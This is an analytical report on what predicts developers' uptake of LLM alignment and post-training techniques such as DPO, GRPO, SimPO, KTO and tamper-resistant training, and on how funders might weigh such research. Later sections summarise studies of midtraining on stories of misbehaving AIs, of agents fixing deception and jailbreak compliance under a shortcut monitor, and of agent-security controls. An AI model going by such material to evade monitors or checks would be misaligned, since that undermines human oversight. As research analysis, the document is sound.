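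TRL added its version of MOPD after Xiaomi had used the technique in a model, and its CISPO option after MiniMax-M1. The library therefore can't explain the first use of either technique, though it may help with later ones.

### What four frameworks cover

Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other libraries in March 2026. The table shows the four most relevant here. PyPI is the public index from which most people install Python software.

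| | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL | LLaMA-Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference training | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others | DPO | None | DPO, KTO, ORPO |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, DAPO and others | PPO |
| Distillation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Work to set up | Low | High | Very high | Low |
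| PyPI downloads a month | 3.0 million | 3,600 | 101,600 | 25,600 |
| GitHub stars | 17,800 | 9,200 | 20,200 | 69,000 |

TRL's own team made this comparison of TRL with its alternatives, and some rows, such as setup effort, are matters of judgment. The method rows are easier to check against the code. LLaMA-Factory's column isn't independent evidence, because LLaMA-Factory runs its preference training and PPO through TRL.

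By this comparison, DPO was available in TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory but not in veRL, which had no preference trainer. Looking only at veRL would make DPO look abandoned, while looking only at LLaMA-Factory would suggest that GRPO was never widely adopted. The grid should therefore name the framework and version behind each "available" entry.

The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as "maintained". Torchtune, another library in the comparison, had gone 11 months without a release, although its code had changed within the previous week or so. It could be listed as unmaintained based on its last release or as maintained based on its last code change.

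The libraries differ as much in the scale of training they support as in the methods they offer. Hugging Face lists veRL as tested on a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3 and R1. TRL can train across several machines, but it has no built-in way to split individual layers between GPUs, a technique that helps when a model is too large for one GPU. Hugging Face names scaling as an area for further work.

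Very large reinforcement learning runs use far more hardware than the single GPU on which TRL users typically start. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts big runs at more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. He says Reflection AI's model Beam used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. That is roughly seven million GPU-hours, nearly 50 times as many as the Olmo 3.1 run, though on different hardware.

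### What downloads, stars and tags measure

Seven of the nine libraries have download figures, and together they come to about 3.87 million a month. The shares are

TRL: 3,000,000 / 3,865,000 = 78%

veRL: 101,600 / 3,865,000 = 2.6%

These figures may not reflect how developers train large models. They rank veRL fourth, behind packages including torchtune, which has had no release in 11 months, and Tinker, which connects users to a managed cloud service. But veRL is the only library in the comparison listed as tested at 671 billion parameters.

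Library download counts have the same weaknesses as model download counts, and indirect installations also inflate them, since installing a project built on TRL usually installs TRL as well. In an extreme hypothetical case where 90% of TRL's downloads were automated or indirect and none of the other libraries' were, TRL would account for 26% of the remaining downloads, behind torchtune at 32%. PyPI's counts also exclude installations made directly from source code, which may be one reason LLaMA-Factory's figure is so low.

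Ranking the libraries by GitHub stars almost reverses their order by downloads. LLaMA-Factory has 55% of the stars among the seven libraries but 0.7% of the downloads, while TRL has 14% of the stars. Stars are a poor measure of use because people can star a library without using it and seldom remove the star when they switch to another.

Tags on Hugging Face are better evidence because they are attached to particular models. TRL can generate a model card that links to the method's paper and lists the software versions, according to Hugging Face's *Major and breaking changes*. The KTO documentation links to every model tagged "kto" and "trl". If the developer of a released model kept the generated card, it could directly support a "used" entry, provided it describes the final weights.

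Counting tagged models is less useful because a tag search can't separate exercises from models that people depend on. The KTO documentation, for example, includes a short script that trains a small Qwen model in about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. A trainer's tag also may not identify the method used. The KTO trainer offers a version of APO, another preference method, as an alternative loss, and the GRPO trainer covers GSPO and most of DAPO. Anyone classifying models by method would also have to check the training settings.

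A missing tag proves very little, since developers who train with their own code have no reason to add one. Tags are therefore best for finding small models to examine by hand. Download counts can show whether many people are installing a library, and stars can show whether it has attracted attention, but neither is enough to justify an entry in the "used" column. Hugging Face acknowledges the same difficulty with TRL, noting that most deployments are private.

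### Frameworks that panel developers name

Most of the few panel developers whose frameworks are known built their own. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with Open Instruct. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 names slime, a reinforcement learning framework the company developed and published, and NVIDIA used its NeMo RL library for the Nemotron 3 family. None of the three appears in Hugging Face's comparison, so even perfect download figures for all nine libraries would not cover them.

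For most of the panel, the framework field is still unresolved. TRL's package page could easily mislead someone coding this field, because it describes DeepSeek's R1 as trained with GRPO and Llama 3 as trained with DPO. Those algorithms are correct, but the descriptions aren't evidence that DeepSeek or Meta ran TRL's code.

### Trainers for safety methods

None of the 17 trainers on TRL's later list is specific to safety. The list is incomplete (it omits the MOPD trainer, for example), so the experimental part could still contain a safety method that isn't listed. Hugging Face's comparison has no row for safety methods, so it doesn't show whether the other libraries include any.

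Most of the safety training in the panel wouldn't need a special trainer, because ordinary SFT and DPO trainers accept safety examples like any others. For the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment, TRL's GRPO trainer accepts custom reward functions. TRL also supports SFT, DPO and GSPO, the methods Scale AI used to harden its Nemotron models. A library can't supply the policy, suitable prompts or a reliable judge, and developing those is much of the work.

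TAR, the tamper-resistance method, is harder to build from these components because none of the 17 trainers simulates attacks during training. Research code published with a paper counts as "available" only if someone maintains it as a public framework.

Hugging Face's promotion rule would make it hard for a TAR trainer to become stable even if somebody contributed one. TAR simulates an attack inside each round of training and shares little with the existing trainers, so the code would probably take a lot of work to maintain. The trainer would need many users to justify that work, and TAR has no confirmed use in the panel.

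## What predicts whether a technique is used

The availability of maintained code can't fully explain which techniques are used. TRL supports DPO, SimPO and KTO, but only DPO has a confirmed use in the panel. Other possible predictors are the size of a technique's measured gain, its simplicity and cost, whether it has been shown to work on large models, whether its authors include a model developer, its effect on the model's other abilities, and commercial or legal pressure.

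### Measured gain

Papers usually promote a technique by its improvement over earlier ones, but SimPO has not spread as quickly as its gains would suggest. *SimPO* reports beating DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. SimPO also raised Google's Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote. Researchers keep publishing such gains. For example, *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over another recent variant on one Mistral model.

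Each of these papers uses its own models, data and settings, so the gains are hard to compare. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and did about 240 training runs on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at similar problems. Computing for the whole study cost about $705.

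A hundred of the runs compared 20 methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. Plain DPO was one of the 20, which leaves 19 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 independent tests would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 19 = 0.0026

No method was significantly better than DPO by this standard. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it was worse, at 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%.

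However, a method could be better than DPO without the difference being statistically significant. ORPO scored 53.9%, four points above DPO, and missed the threshold for significance. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If another method varied as much, its average would have to differ from DPO's by about six points to be significant. Li puts the detectable difference at about one point, which looks far too optimistic. The five runs also may not have been fully independent, because a bug had fed many of the models their data in the same order every time. Li fixed the bug and repeated the main comparisons, which gave the same ranking.

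SimPO's poor result probably has more to do with its settings. Li set β to 0.1 and trained for three epochs. *SimPO* recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) warns that a β of 0.1 with three epochs makes SimPO's performance collapse.

The ranking also changed with the size of the model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

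| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while the reverse is true of SFT. The switch probably isn't due to LoRA, which takes fewer resources than full training because it adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar scores. But Li used only LoRA at 7 billion, so couldn't rule it out as the cause.

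Formatting seems to explain more. Only answers in the expected format count toward the scores, and with a more lenient grader the 3-billion-parameter starting model gets 62.9% instead of 10.7%. At 7 billion parameters, lenient grading lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 points to 80.3%, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6.

The choice of method mattered even less on other tests. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by about one point, compared with about 50 for changing the model's size. These results come from one model family and include no tests of chat, coding or safety, so they are only indirect evidence about methods meant to make assistants helpful or harmless.

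In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested larger models on chat prompts. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and tuned each method's settings. They used the same reward model to pick the preferred answers for training and to grade the results, so a low score meant that the method had failed to learn the reward model's preferences. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting SFT model's.

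| Method | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RPO | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Online RPO, scored by the judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO, scored by a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

RPO, NVIDIA's own method, trains on how much better the preferred answer is, while DPO uses only which one is better. The first three methods scored about the same, and KTO scored lower. The 70-billion figures come from single runs, so small differences there mean little. The last two rows differ far more. Generating fresh answers during training helped when the judge itself scored them, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers had to train a substitute judge from the preference pairs. A developer would do better to improve its judge than to look for a new loss.

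*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, with at least 24 combinations of settings tried for each. It divides them into pairwise and pointwise methods. Pairwise methods, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Pointwise methods raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately, even when the model already ranks them correctly.

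On Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that tuned methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. This is slightly too favorable to DPO, since ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B and SimPO did best on one of the tests on Mistral 7B, but no method did best consistently.

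Developers can also run their own comparisons, as the Allen Institute did in *Tulu 3*. The starting model averaged 55.7. SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 with two settings, DPO 55.2, and PPO at best 55.5. Length-normalized DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on its settings, a wider range than the gap between any two methods' best scores. It also had the most chances to score well, because the institute tried six settings for it, two for SimPO and one for standard DPO.

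*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a closer result. On the same data, DPO raised the average score of the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (October 2026) found no consistent advantage for IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO in writing product reviews and defaulted to DPO.

A published gain over DPO is a poor predictor of whether developers will use a method. The gain often shrinks or reverses when someone else runs the comparison, and a developer who tests several methods may not be able to tell a real improvement from settings that happened to work well. Consistently worse results than DPO are more informative. KTO's results at 70 billion parameters, for example, would give a developer with paired data little reason to choose it.

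### Simplicity and memory cost

DPO's main benefit to developers was that it needed much less compute than PPO. In the Allen Institute's comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs), while DPO took about four hours on one. PPO therefore used about 14 times as many node-hours, and its average scores were slightly lower. *Tulu 3* notes that more tuning might have improved PPO, but that would have required many more of these runs.

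PPO and GRPO take more compute than DPO mostly because they generate new answers during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that they have to generate these answers one token at a time. DPO processes existing answers, whose tokens are all known in advance, so it needs about as much compute as SFT.

GRPO keeps the slow generation step, and its main saving comes from dropping PPO's value model, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains. GRPO also needs less tuning. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s comparison on math problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of λ (0.95), which controls how heavily PPO relies on its value model's estimates. PPO nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised λ to 1.0. So a developer could get similar results from PPO, but only with more tuning and memory.

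SimPO saves memory by not needing a reference model, but DPO users can get much of the same saving, and SimPO can require more tuning. *Dr. SoW* (2024) chose SimPO partly for its efficiency, but had to search for suitable settings on every dataset because training was unstable.

ORPO also loses much of its simplicity in practice, because the version that performs well has as many stages as DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that one-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.1% when they ran SFT first and 23.4% for DPO.

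DPO and GRPO replaced PPO, which needs a lot of compute, whereas SimPO, ORPO and KTO compete with DPO, which already needs little. KTO removes the need to collect preference pairs, but Alibaba and the Allen Institute could generate pairs automatically in large numbers. How much compute or data collection a technique saves over what developers already use therefore seems to predict its use better than its simplicity does. This fits the cases so far, although there are very few of them.

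### Authors, code and defaults

A company can more easily adopt a technique it invented, because it needs no convincing to try it and already has working code and people who know the settings. Examples are GRPO at DeepSeek, MOPD at Xiaomi and RPO at NVIDIA. Sun and colleagues provide firsthand evidence for RPO, stating that NVIDIA introduced it when training Nemotron-4 340B.

But this predictor is biased in favor of companies. A company can try ten ideas, use one and publish only that one, while university researchers usually publish ideas before any developer has tried them. Company-led techniques would then be used at a higher rate even if companies' ideas were no better.

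DPO had no such advantage, since all its authors were at Stanford. It was easy to try, and Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". Other users later struggled to find suitable learning rates. Public code such as TRL's probably matters more for a technique like DPO than for one whose inventors train large models themselves.

Once enough people use a technique, its popularity becomes another reason to choose it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) studies preference datasets using only DPO, partly because so many open datasets already exist for it. Its advice on data therefore also helps people who use DPO. A newer method such as SimPO has to be good enough to outweigh this advantage, even if the two methods would have been equally attractive in 2023.

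### Proof on a large model

The DPO paper tested only small models, and Meta ran its own comparison before using DPO on a model with 405 billion parameters. Often only a developer can afford the decisive large-scale test, and it runs that test when it is already considering the technique. Evidence that a technique works at scale is therefore hard to separate from its adoption.

OpenAI has published a test of this kind in which the technique did poorly. Language models train on text that includes many stories about deceptive or dangerous AI, and some researchers worry that the models learn to behave the same way. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that training on synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AIs might help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea in midtraining,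 an extra stage between pretraining and post-training.

The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, one on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong action, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR for reasoning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

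They tested behavior at increasing distances from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios.** The three versions came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found.
- **Chat.** The tests included obeying OpenAI's rules for its models and avoiding deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT. The two versions with extra documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those two the version trained on bad examples did better.
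- **Tasks in which the model acts as an agent.** The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

The extra stage didn't harm the models' scores in science or programming, but a developer would have had little reason to add it. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and suggests that using other documents, or adding them earlier, might work better. It chose midtraining over pretraining partly because midtraining is easier to test safely and so "more likely to be adopted".

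Good results at large scale don't guarantee that a technique will be used either. SimPO roughly matched DPO at 70 billion parameters in NVIDIA's study, but it has no confirmed use in the panel.

### Effect on capability and outside pressure

The idea that developers avoid techniques with a high alignment tax fits tamper-resistant training, since TAR weakened models in outside tests. It doesn't help explain why developers chose DPO over SimPO, because none of the methods Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters moved the average score on three general reasoning benchmarks by more than 0.3 points from the starting model's. Developers also have an obvious reason to use techniques that improve capability, and they have used both DPO and GRPO for that purpose.

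There is very little evidence on how commercial and legal pressure affects which techniques are used. Developers in the panel mostly give technical reasons for choosing an algorithm, such as compute requirements, stability and benchmark scores. Companies can sell better coding and reasoning, which plausibly encouraged them to adopt GRPO. They have less to gain from tamper resistance, because it mostly protects people other than those choosing a model. A law could change that, but testing its effect would require comparing similar releases before and after it came into force.

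### How long uptake takes

A technique that nobody has used yet may be a failure or may just be new. Survival analysis accounts for this by counting a recent technique only for the time researchers have been able to observe it. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died.

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, applied it to 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. They measured the time until a paper first appeared in a code repository or a patent. Their method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the probability that a paper is still waiting after time t:

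S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every time up to t at which an event occurs

Here n is the number of papers still being tracked that have no patent citation just before that time, and d is the number that receive their first one at that time. A 2021 paper with no patent citation by the end of 2022 stays in n for its first year or so, then drops out without ever being counted as a failure.

The typical wait was about one year for repositories and more than eight years for patents. Of the 1,747 papers, 860 (49%) had reached a repository and only 97 (6%) a patent. With so few patents and at most about eight years of data, the patent wait is best read as a minimum. The repository figure probably makes uptake look easier than it is, because a repository may be the researchers' own code, and Septiandri and colleagues deliberately added papers with public code to the collection they searched.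 For an alignment technique, a repository is better evidence of availability than of use.

For three techniques, we can easily calculate the lag between the paper and the release of the first panel model with a confirmed use.

| Technique | Paper | First confirmed panel use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 10 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, July 2024 | 14 months |
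| On-policy distillation | June 2023 | MiMo Flash V2, around the start of 2026 | About 30 months |

The 30-month lag for distillation is measured from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), which proposed GKD. That lag could easily be too long, because the distillation entries for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are still unresolved. It is quite possible that Gemma 3 used GKD, since Google makes Gemma and Google DeepMind researchers led the paper. In that case, the lag would fall to 21 months.

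The other two lags depend on what counts as a release. Hugging Face's Zephyr-β used DPO only five months after the DPO paper. DeepSeek had already trained a math model with GRPO in the paper that introduced the method, and counting that model would make the lag zero.

Looking only at techniques that developers adopted makes uptake seem faster than it is. The average of the three lags is 18 months. Now add three techniques with no confirmed use by December 2026: TAR after 28 months, SimPO after 31 and KTO after 34. The estimate becomes:

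- after 10 months: 5/6 = 0.83
- after 14 months: 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67
- after 30 months: 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44

TAR leaves the count at 28 months, so only three unused techniques remain in it at 30. The probability that a technique is still unused first falls below one half at 30 months, much later than the 18-month average suggests. This illustrates the method but isn't a usable forecast, because the six techniques were chosen for what happened to them, and an undocumented use of SimPO or KTO would change the result.

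Another approach is to fit a curve to the growth in users. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face* (2025) does this for models, using three parameters to describe how quickly and for how long people build on them. Only four developers in the panel are confirmed to have used DPO, so a three-parameter curve would fit the data well but have almost no predictive value.

### Five techniques compared

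The table compares each technique with the method it would replace. DPO and GRPO would replace PPO, SimPO and KTO would replace DPO, and TAR would replace ordinary safety training.

| Predictor | DPO | SimPO | KTO | GRPO | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | About equal | Inconsistent | Usually none | Small after tuning | Large in its own paper, less in outside tests |
| Simpler or cheaper | Yes, by a lot | Less memory, more tuning | No pairs needed | Yes | No |
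| Maintained code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first | No |
| Proof at large scale | From Meta's own trial | Yes, level with DPO | Tested, but behind DPO | From DeepSeek's own runs | No |
| Panel developer among authors | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on capability | Neutral or positive | Mostly neutral | Mostly neutral | Positive | Negative |
| Commercial or legal pressure | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably commercial | Little |
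| Models with confirmed use | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the row for a large saving over the existing method clearly separates DPO and GRPO from the other three techniques. The capability row comes close, but its scores of "mostly neutral" and "neutral or positive" differ little. Some entries also include evidence that appeared after developers had chosen their methods. For example, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter test of SimPO came out after Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and the Allen Institute had chosen DPO for their 2024 models, so it can't have influenced those choices.

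### Regression and matched comparisons

Five techniques are too few for a regression to estimate how much each of the seven predictors matters while holding the others constant, because many different combinations of weights would fit the outcomes perfectly. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, can fail even with one predictor. If every technique with a large saving is used and no other technique is, the fit keeps improving as the estimated effect grows, so there is no finite best estimate.

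A perfect match can also be luck. If someone filled in a yes-or-no predictor by flipping a coin for each technique, it would match all five outcomes with a probability of 1/32. With seven such predictors, the chance of at least one perfect match is

1 − (31/32)⁷ = 0.20

One clean row in the table is weak evidence by itself. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per predictor, which would mean 70 adopted techniques. Splitting methods more finely to reach 70 wouldn't help much, because developers copy one another, so decisions to use a dozen versions of GRPO would not be independent.

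Matching techniques that are alike in most respects but differ in uptake makes better use of a few cases. GRPO and RLOO are a good pair because both papers came out in February 2024 and the methods work in much the same way. RLOO's authors were mostly at Cohere, which also trains language models, so company authorship doesn't explain the difference in uptake. GRPO has six confirmed uses in the panel and RLOO has none, although Sun and colleagues report that NVIDIA used RLOO for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model based on Llama. A plausible reason for the difference is GRPO's association with DeepSeek-R1, which many other developers studied closely. If so, the success of the first well-known model to use a technique helps predict the technique's uptake.

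DPO and SimPO are another pair that use the same kind of data and are supported in the same library. They differ in how much tuning they need, and they appeared a year apart, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more. Adding IPO to the comparison might help, since it came out between them and keeps the reference model.

The most useful comparisons are between methods tried by the same developer, because the staff, data and hardware were largely the same for each. Meta tried PPO and DPO for the same models, and the Allen Institute tried four methods from one starting point. The developers wrote the published accounts themselves and covered only the methods they thought worth trying. Neither *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* nor *Tulu 3* mentions a trial of KTO, so its absence from those models may mean that nobody tested it.

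## Using evidence of uptake to choose research

A funder deciding whether to pay for more work on a method like KTO would want to know whether developers tried it and rejected it or never tried it. The funder would also want to know how much good the method could do, and uptake is a poor guide to that. DPO is widely used but did little for safety in Olmo 3. Safeguards against tampering could prevent serious harm, but none has a confirmed use in the panel.

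### Uptake as one part of an estimate

Uptake is more useful as evidence for one term in a rough estimate of a project's value:

value = (chance the method works at the target scale) × (chance developers use it if it works) × (benefit if they use it) + (value by other routes)

The benefit should include only what wouldn't have happened anyway. If three companies are already working on the same reinforcement learning method, a grant may bring it forward by only a few months. "Other routes" includes negative results that save other people time and findings that developers use without adopting the method. For example, the SimPO paper helped the Allen Institute choose settings for Tülu 3, which did not use SimPO.

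Take two invented projects that cost the same. The first is a cheaper form of preference training, with a 50% chance of working on large models, a 60% chance of use if it works, and a benefit of 1. The second is a safeguard against tampering, with chances of 20% and 5% and a benefit of 20. Leaving other routes aside, the estimates are

first project: 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30

second project: 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.20

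The first project looks better if the second has a 5% chance of use. At 15%, the second project's value is 0.60, twice that of the first. The two have equal value at 7.5%.

Nobody can estimate a chance of use that precisely. Suppose the funder looked up 20 earlier safeguards that worked and found that developers used one of them. That suggests a 5% chance, but if the true rate were 15%, developers would have used at most one safeguard in a sample of 20 about 18% of the time.

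Estimates like this can also easily count failure twice, because the uptake rate for all published safeguards already reflects the ones that fail. Suppose that one in five safeguards works and that developers use 5% of all those published. If they never use one that fails, they must be using 25% of those that work. The second project would then be worth 0.2 × 0.25 × 20 = 1.0, five times the figure above. Most counts of uptake, including the panel's, cover all published techniques rather than only those that work. TAR's lack of users, for instance, probably reflects its poor results in outside tests more than any unwillingness among developers to use a good safeguard.

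In the same example, raising the second project's chance of use from 5% to 15% adds 0.40, more than the first project's entire value. Paying someone to maintain code for a promising safeguard, or to test it on a large model, could therefore be a better investment than funding a new method. This assumes that such work would triple the chance of use, which is a guess.

### Favoring methods that developers can adopt

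Developers learn things from running products that researchers can't easily learn from experiments, so their choices deserve attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which can run commands and edit files for a user. It compares academic papers with 21 agent products as of April 2026.

| Security mechanism | Papers | Products |
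|---|---|---|
| The user sets limits, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
| The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| The user writes a policy | 13 | 14 |
| The user labels which data to trust | 8 | 0 |
| A language model checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call the products a natural experiment. They argue that since so many companies settled on human involvement, researchers should work on making it less tiring and more reliable.

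Wang and colleagues' abstract describes the two mechanisms that no product uses as the most heavily studied, but by their own count written policies have the most papers, and the three mechanisms in use account for 22 of the 35. The clearer mismatch is that most products let users set limits, but only four papers study how. The zero counts for the two unused mechanisms are also less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues note that users can't see a model checking actions in the background, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a closed product does it. Under the panel's rules, some of those entries would be "not stated".

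Even a correct count wouldn't show that the popular mechanisms are good. Wang and colleagues themselves describe people approving so many requests that they stop reading them, and permissions that widen over time and never narrow. Approval prompts may be common partly because they are easy to build.

A funder who follows uptake also adopts companies' priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. The study split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave the companies 1,527 papers with an average of 78 citations and the universities 3,578 with an average of 22.

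Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, so the universities were not filling the gap left by companies. Strauss and colleagues say one reason is that companies seldom share their records of how people use their models.

These percentages come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which is imprecise (only 18% of the finance papers were about safety). The study also measures what researchers write about, not which methods companies use. But research on how a chatbot affects its users may never produce a training method, and it would score zero on a measure based on technical reports. Ease of adoption is a sensible way to choose between methods only when they have the same purpose, as two preference losses do.

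### Funding unused methods as insurance

No model in the panel from before 2026 is confirmed to have used on-policy distillation, but most of the 2026 models used it. A funder who judged the technique by its uptake in 2024 would have badly underrated it.

Experts also recommend work on safeguards that developers don't report using. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published an agenda for AI safety research. They made open-weight models a priority, estimating that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Their recommendations include filtering training data, testing before release what a model could do if retrained for harm, and developing unlearning methods that resist tampering. They also recommend work on tracing harmful copies and helping society withstand misuse, because prevention alone won't be enough once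 the weights are public.

This agreement is decent evidence that the problem matters, but weaker evidence that any particular method will solve it. It also isn't fully independent of the research discussed earlier, since Casper and Galeev were among the agenda's lead writers.

Insurance pays out only in some futures, which the estimate can take into account. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will require tamper resistance, and that such a rule would raise the chance of use from 5% to 50%. The overall chance is then

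0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

and the second project is worth 0.56. A funder who can't name an event that would make an unused method valuable should be suspicious of the argument, because it could justify almost anything. The method also has to work on models that don't exist yet.

AI agents may make it less useful to stock up on methods in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program in August 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure as follows:

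1. An agent read a survey of published methods and the results of earlier attempts.
2. It proposed a method and wrote the code, which a monitor checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the model on several safety benchmarks, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

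For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour per agent, excluding GPUs.

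The comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods also weakened instruction following, which might put off a developer. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten failures, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods still passed the check for lost capability because it could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

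The agents relied heavily on existing research. Of their methods against power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. This compares one run with another, so the difference could be noise. If it holds up, a paper that no developer has used can still be useful to agents that design new methods. Papers outside the mainstream would probably be less useful to them, given how quickly the agents settled on familiar approaches.

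The study's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more modest and more accurate. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and tamper resistance wasn't one of the ten failures. The results weaken the case for paying people to invent more fixes for sycophancy in small models. They matter much less for problems that nobody can yet measure well, where funding research as insurance makes more sense.

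### Changing incentives and rules

Some methods may go unused because they would hurt the developer while benefiting other people. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing a model's coding ability, which attackers can misuse. Doing so would hurt a company's business because customers value that ability. The Singapore agenda says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without incentives and accountability. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as limited adoption and safeguards that people can remove.

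In the invented example, a rule that guaranteed use of the second project's safeguard would raise its value from 0.20 to

0.2 × 1 × 20 = 4.0

Research that guaranteed the safeguard would work, without affecting its chance of use, would raise the value only to

1 × 0.05 × 20 = 1.0

Neither guarantee is realistic, but the difference between them shows why someone who thinks developers are unwilling to use safeguards would rather change the rules than fund another method.

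This reasoning fails if a rule takes effect before the method is ready. In the example, the safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, in which case a rule requiring it would burden developers and falsely reassure the public. This is a serious concern for tamper-resistant training, which outside testers have repeatedly broken. The case for rules is stronger for filtering pretraining data, which has held up well in tests on small models. Requiring developers to report what they filtered would burden them less than requiring them to filter, and would also fill in many of the panel's "not stated" cells.

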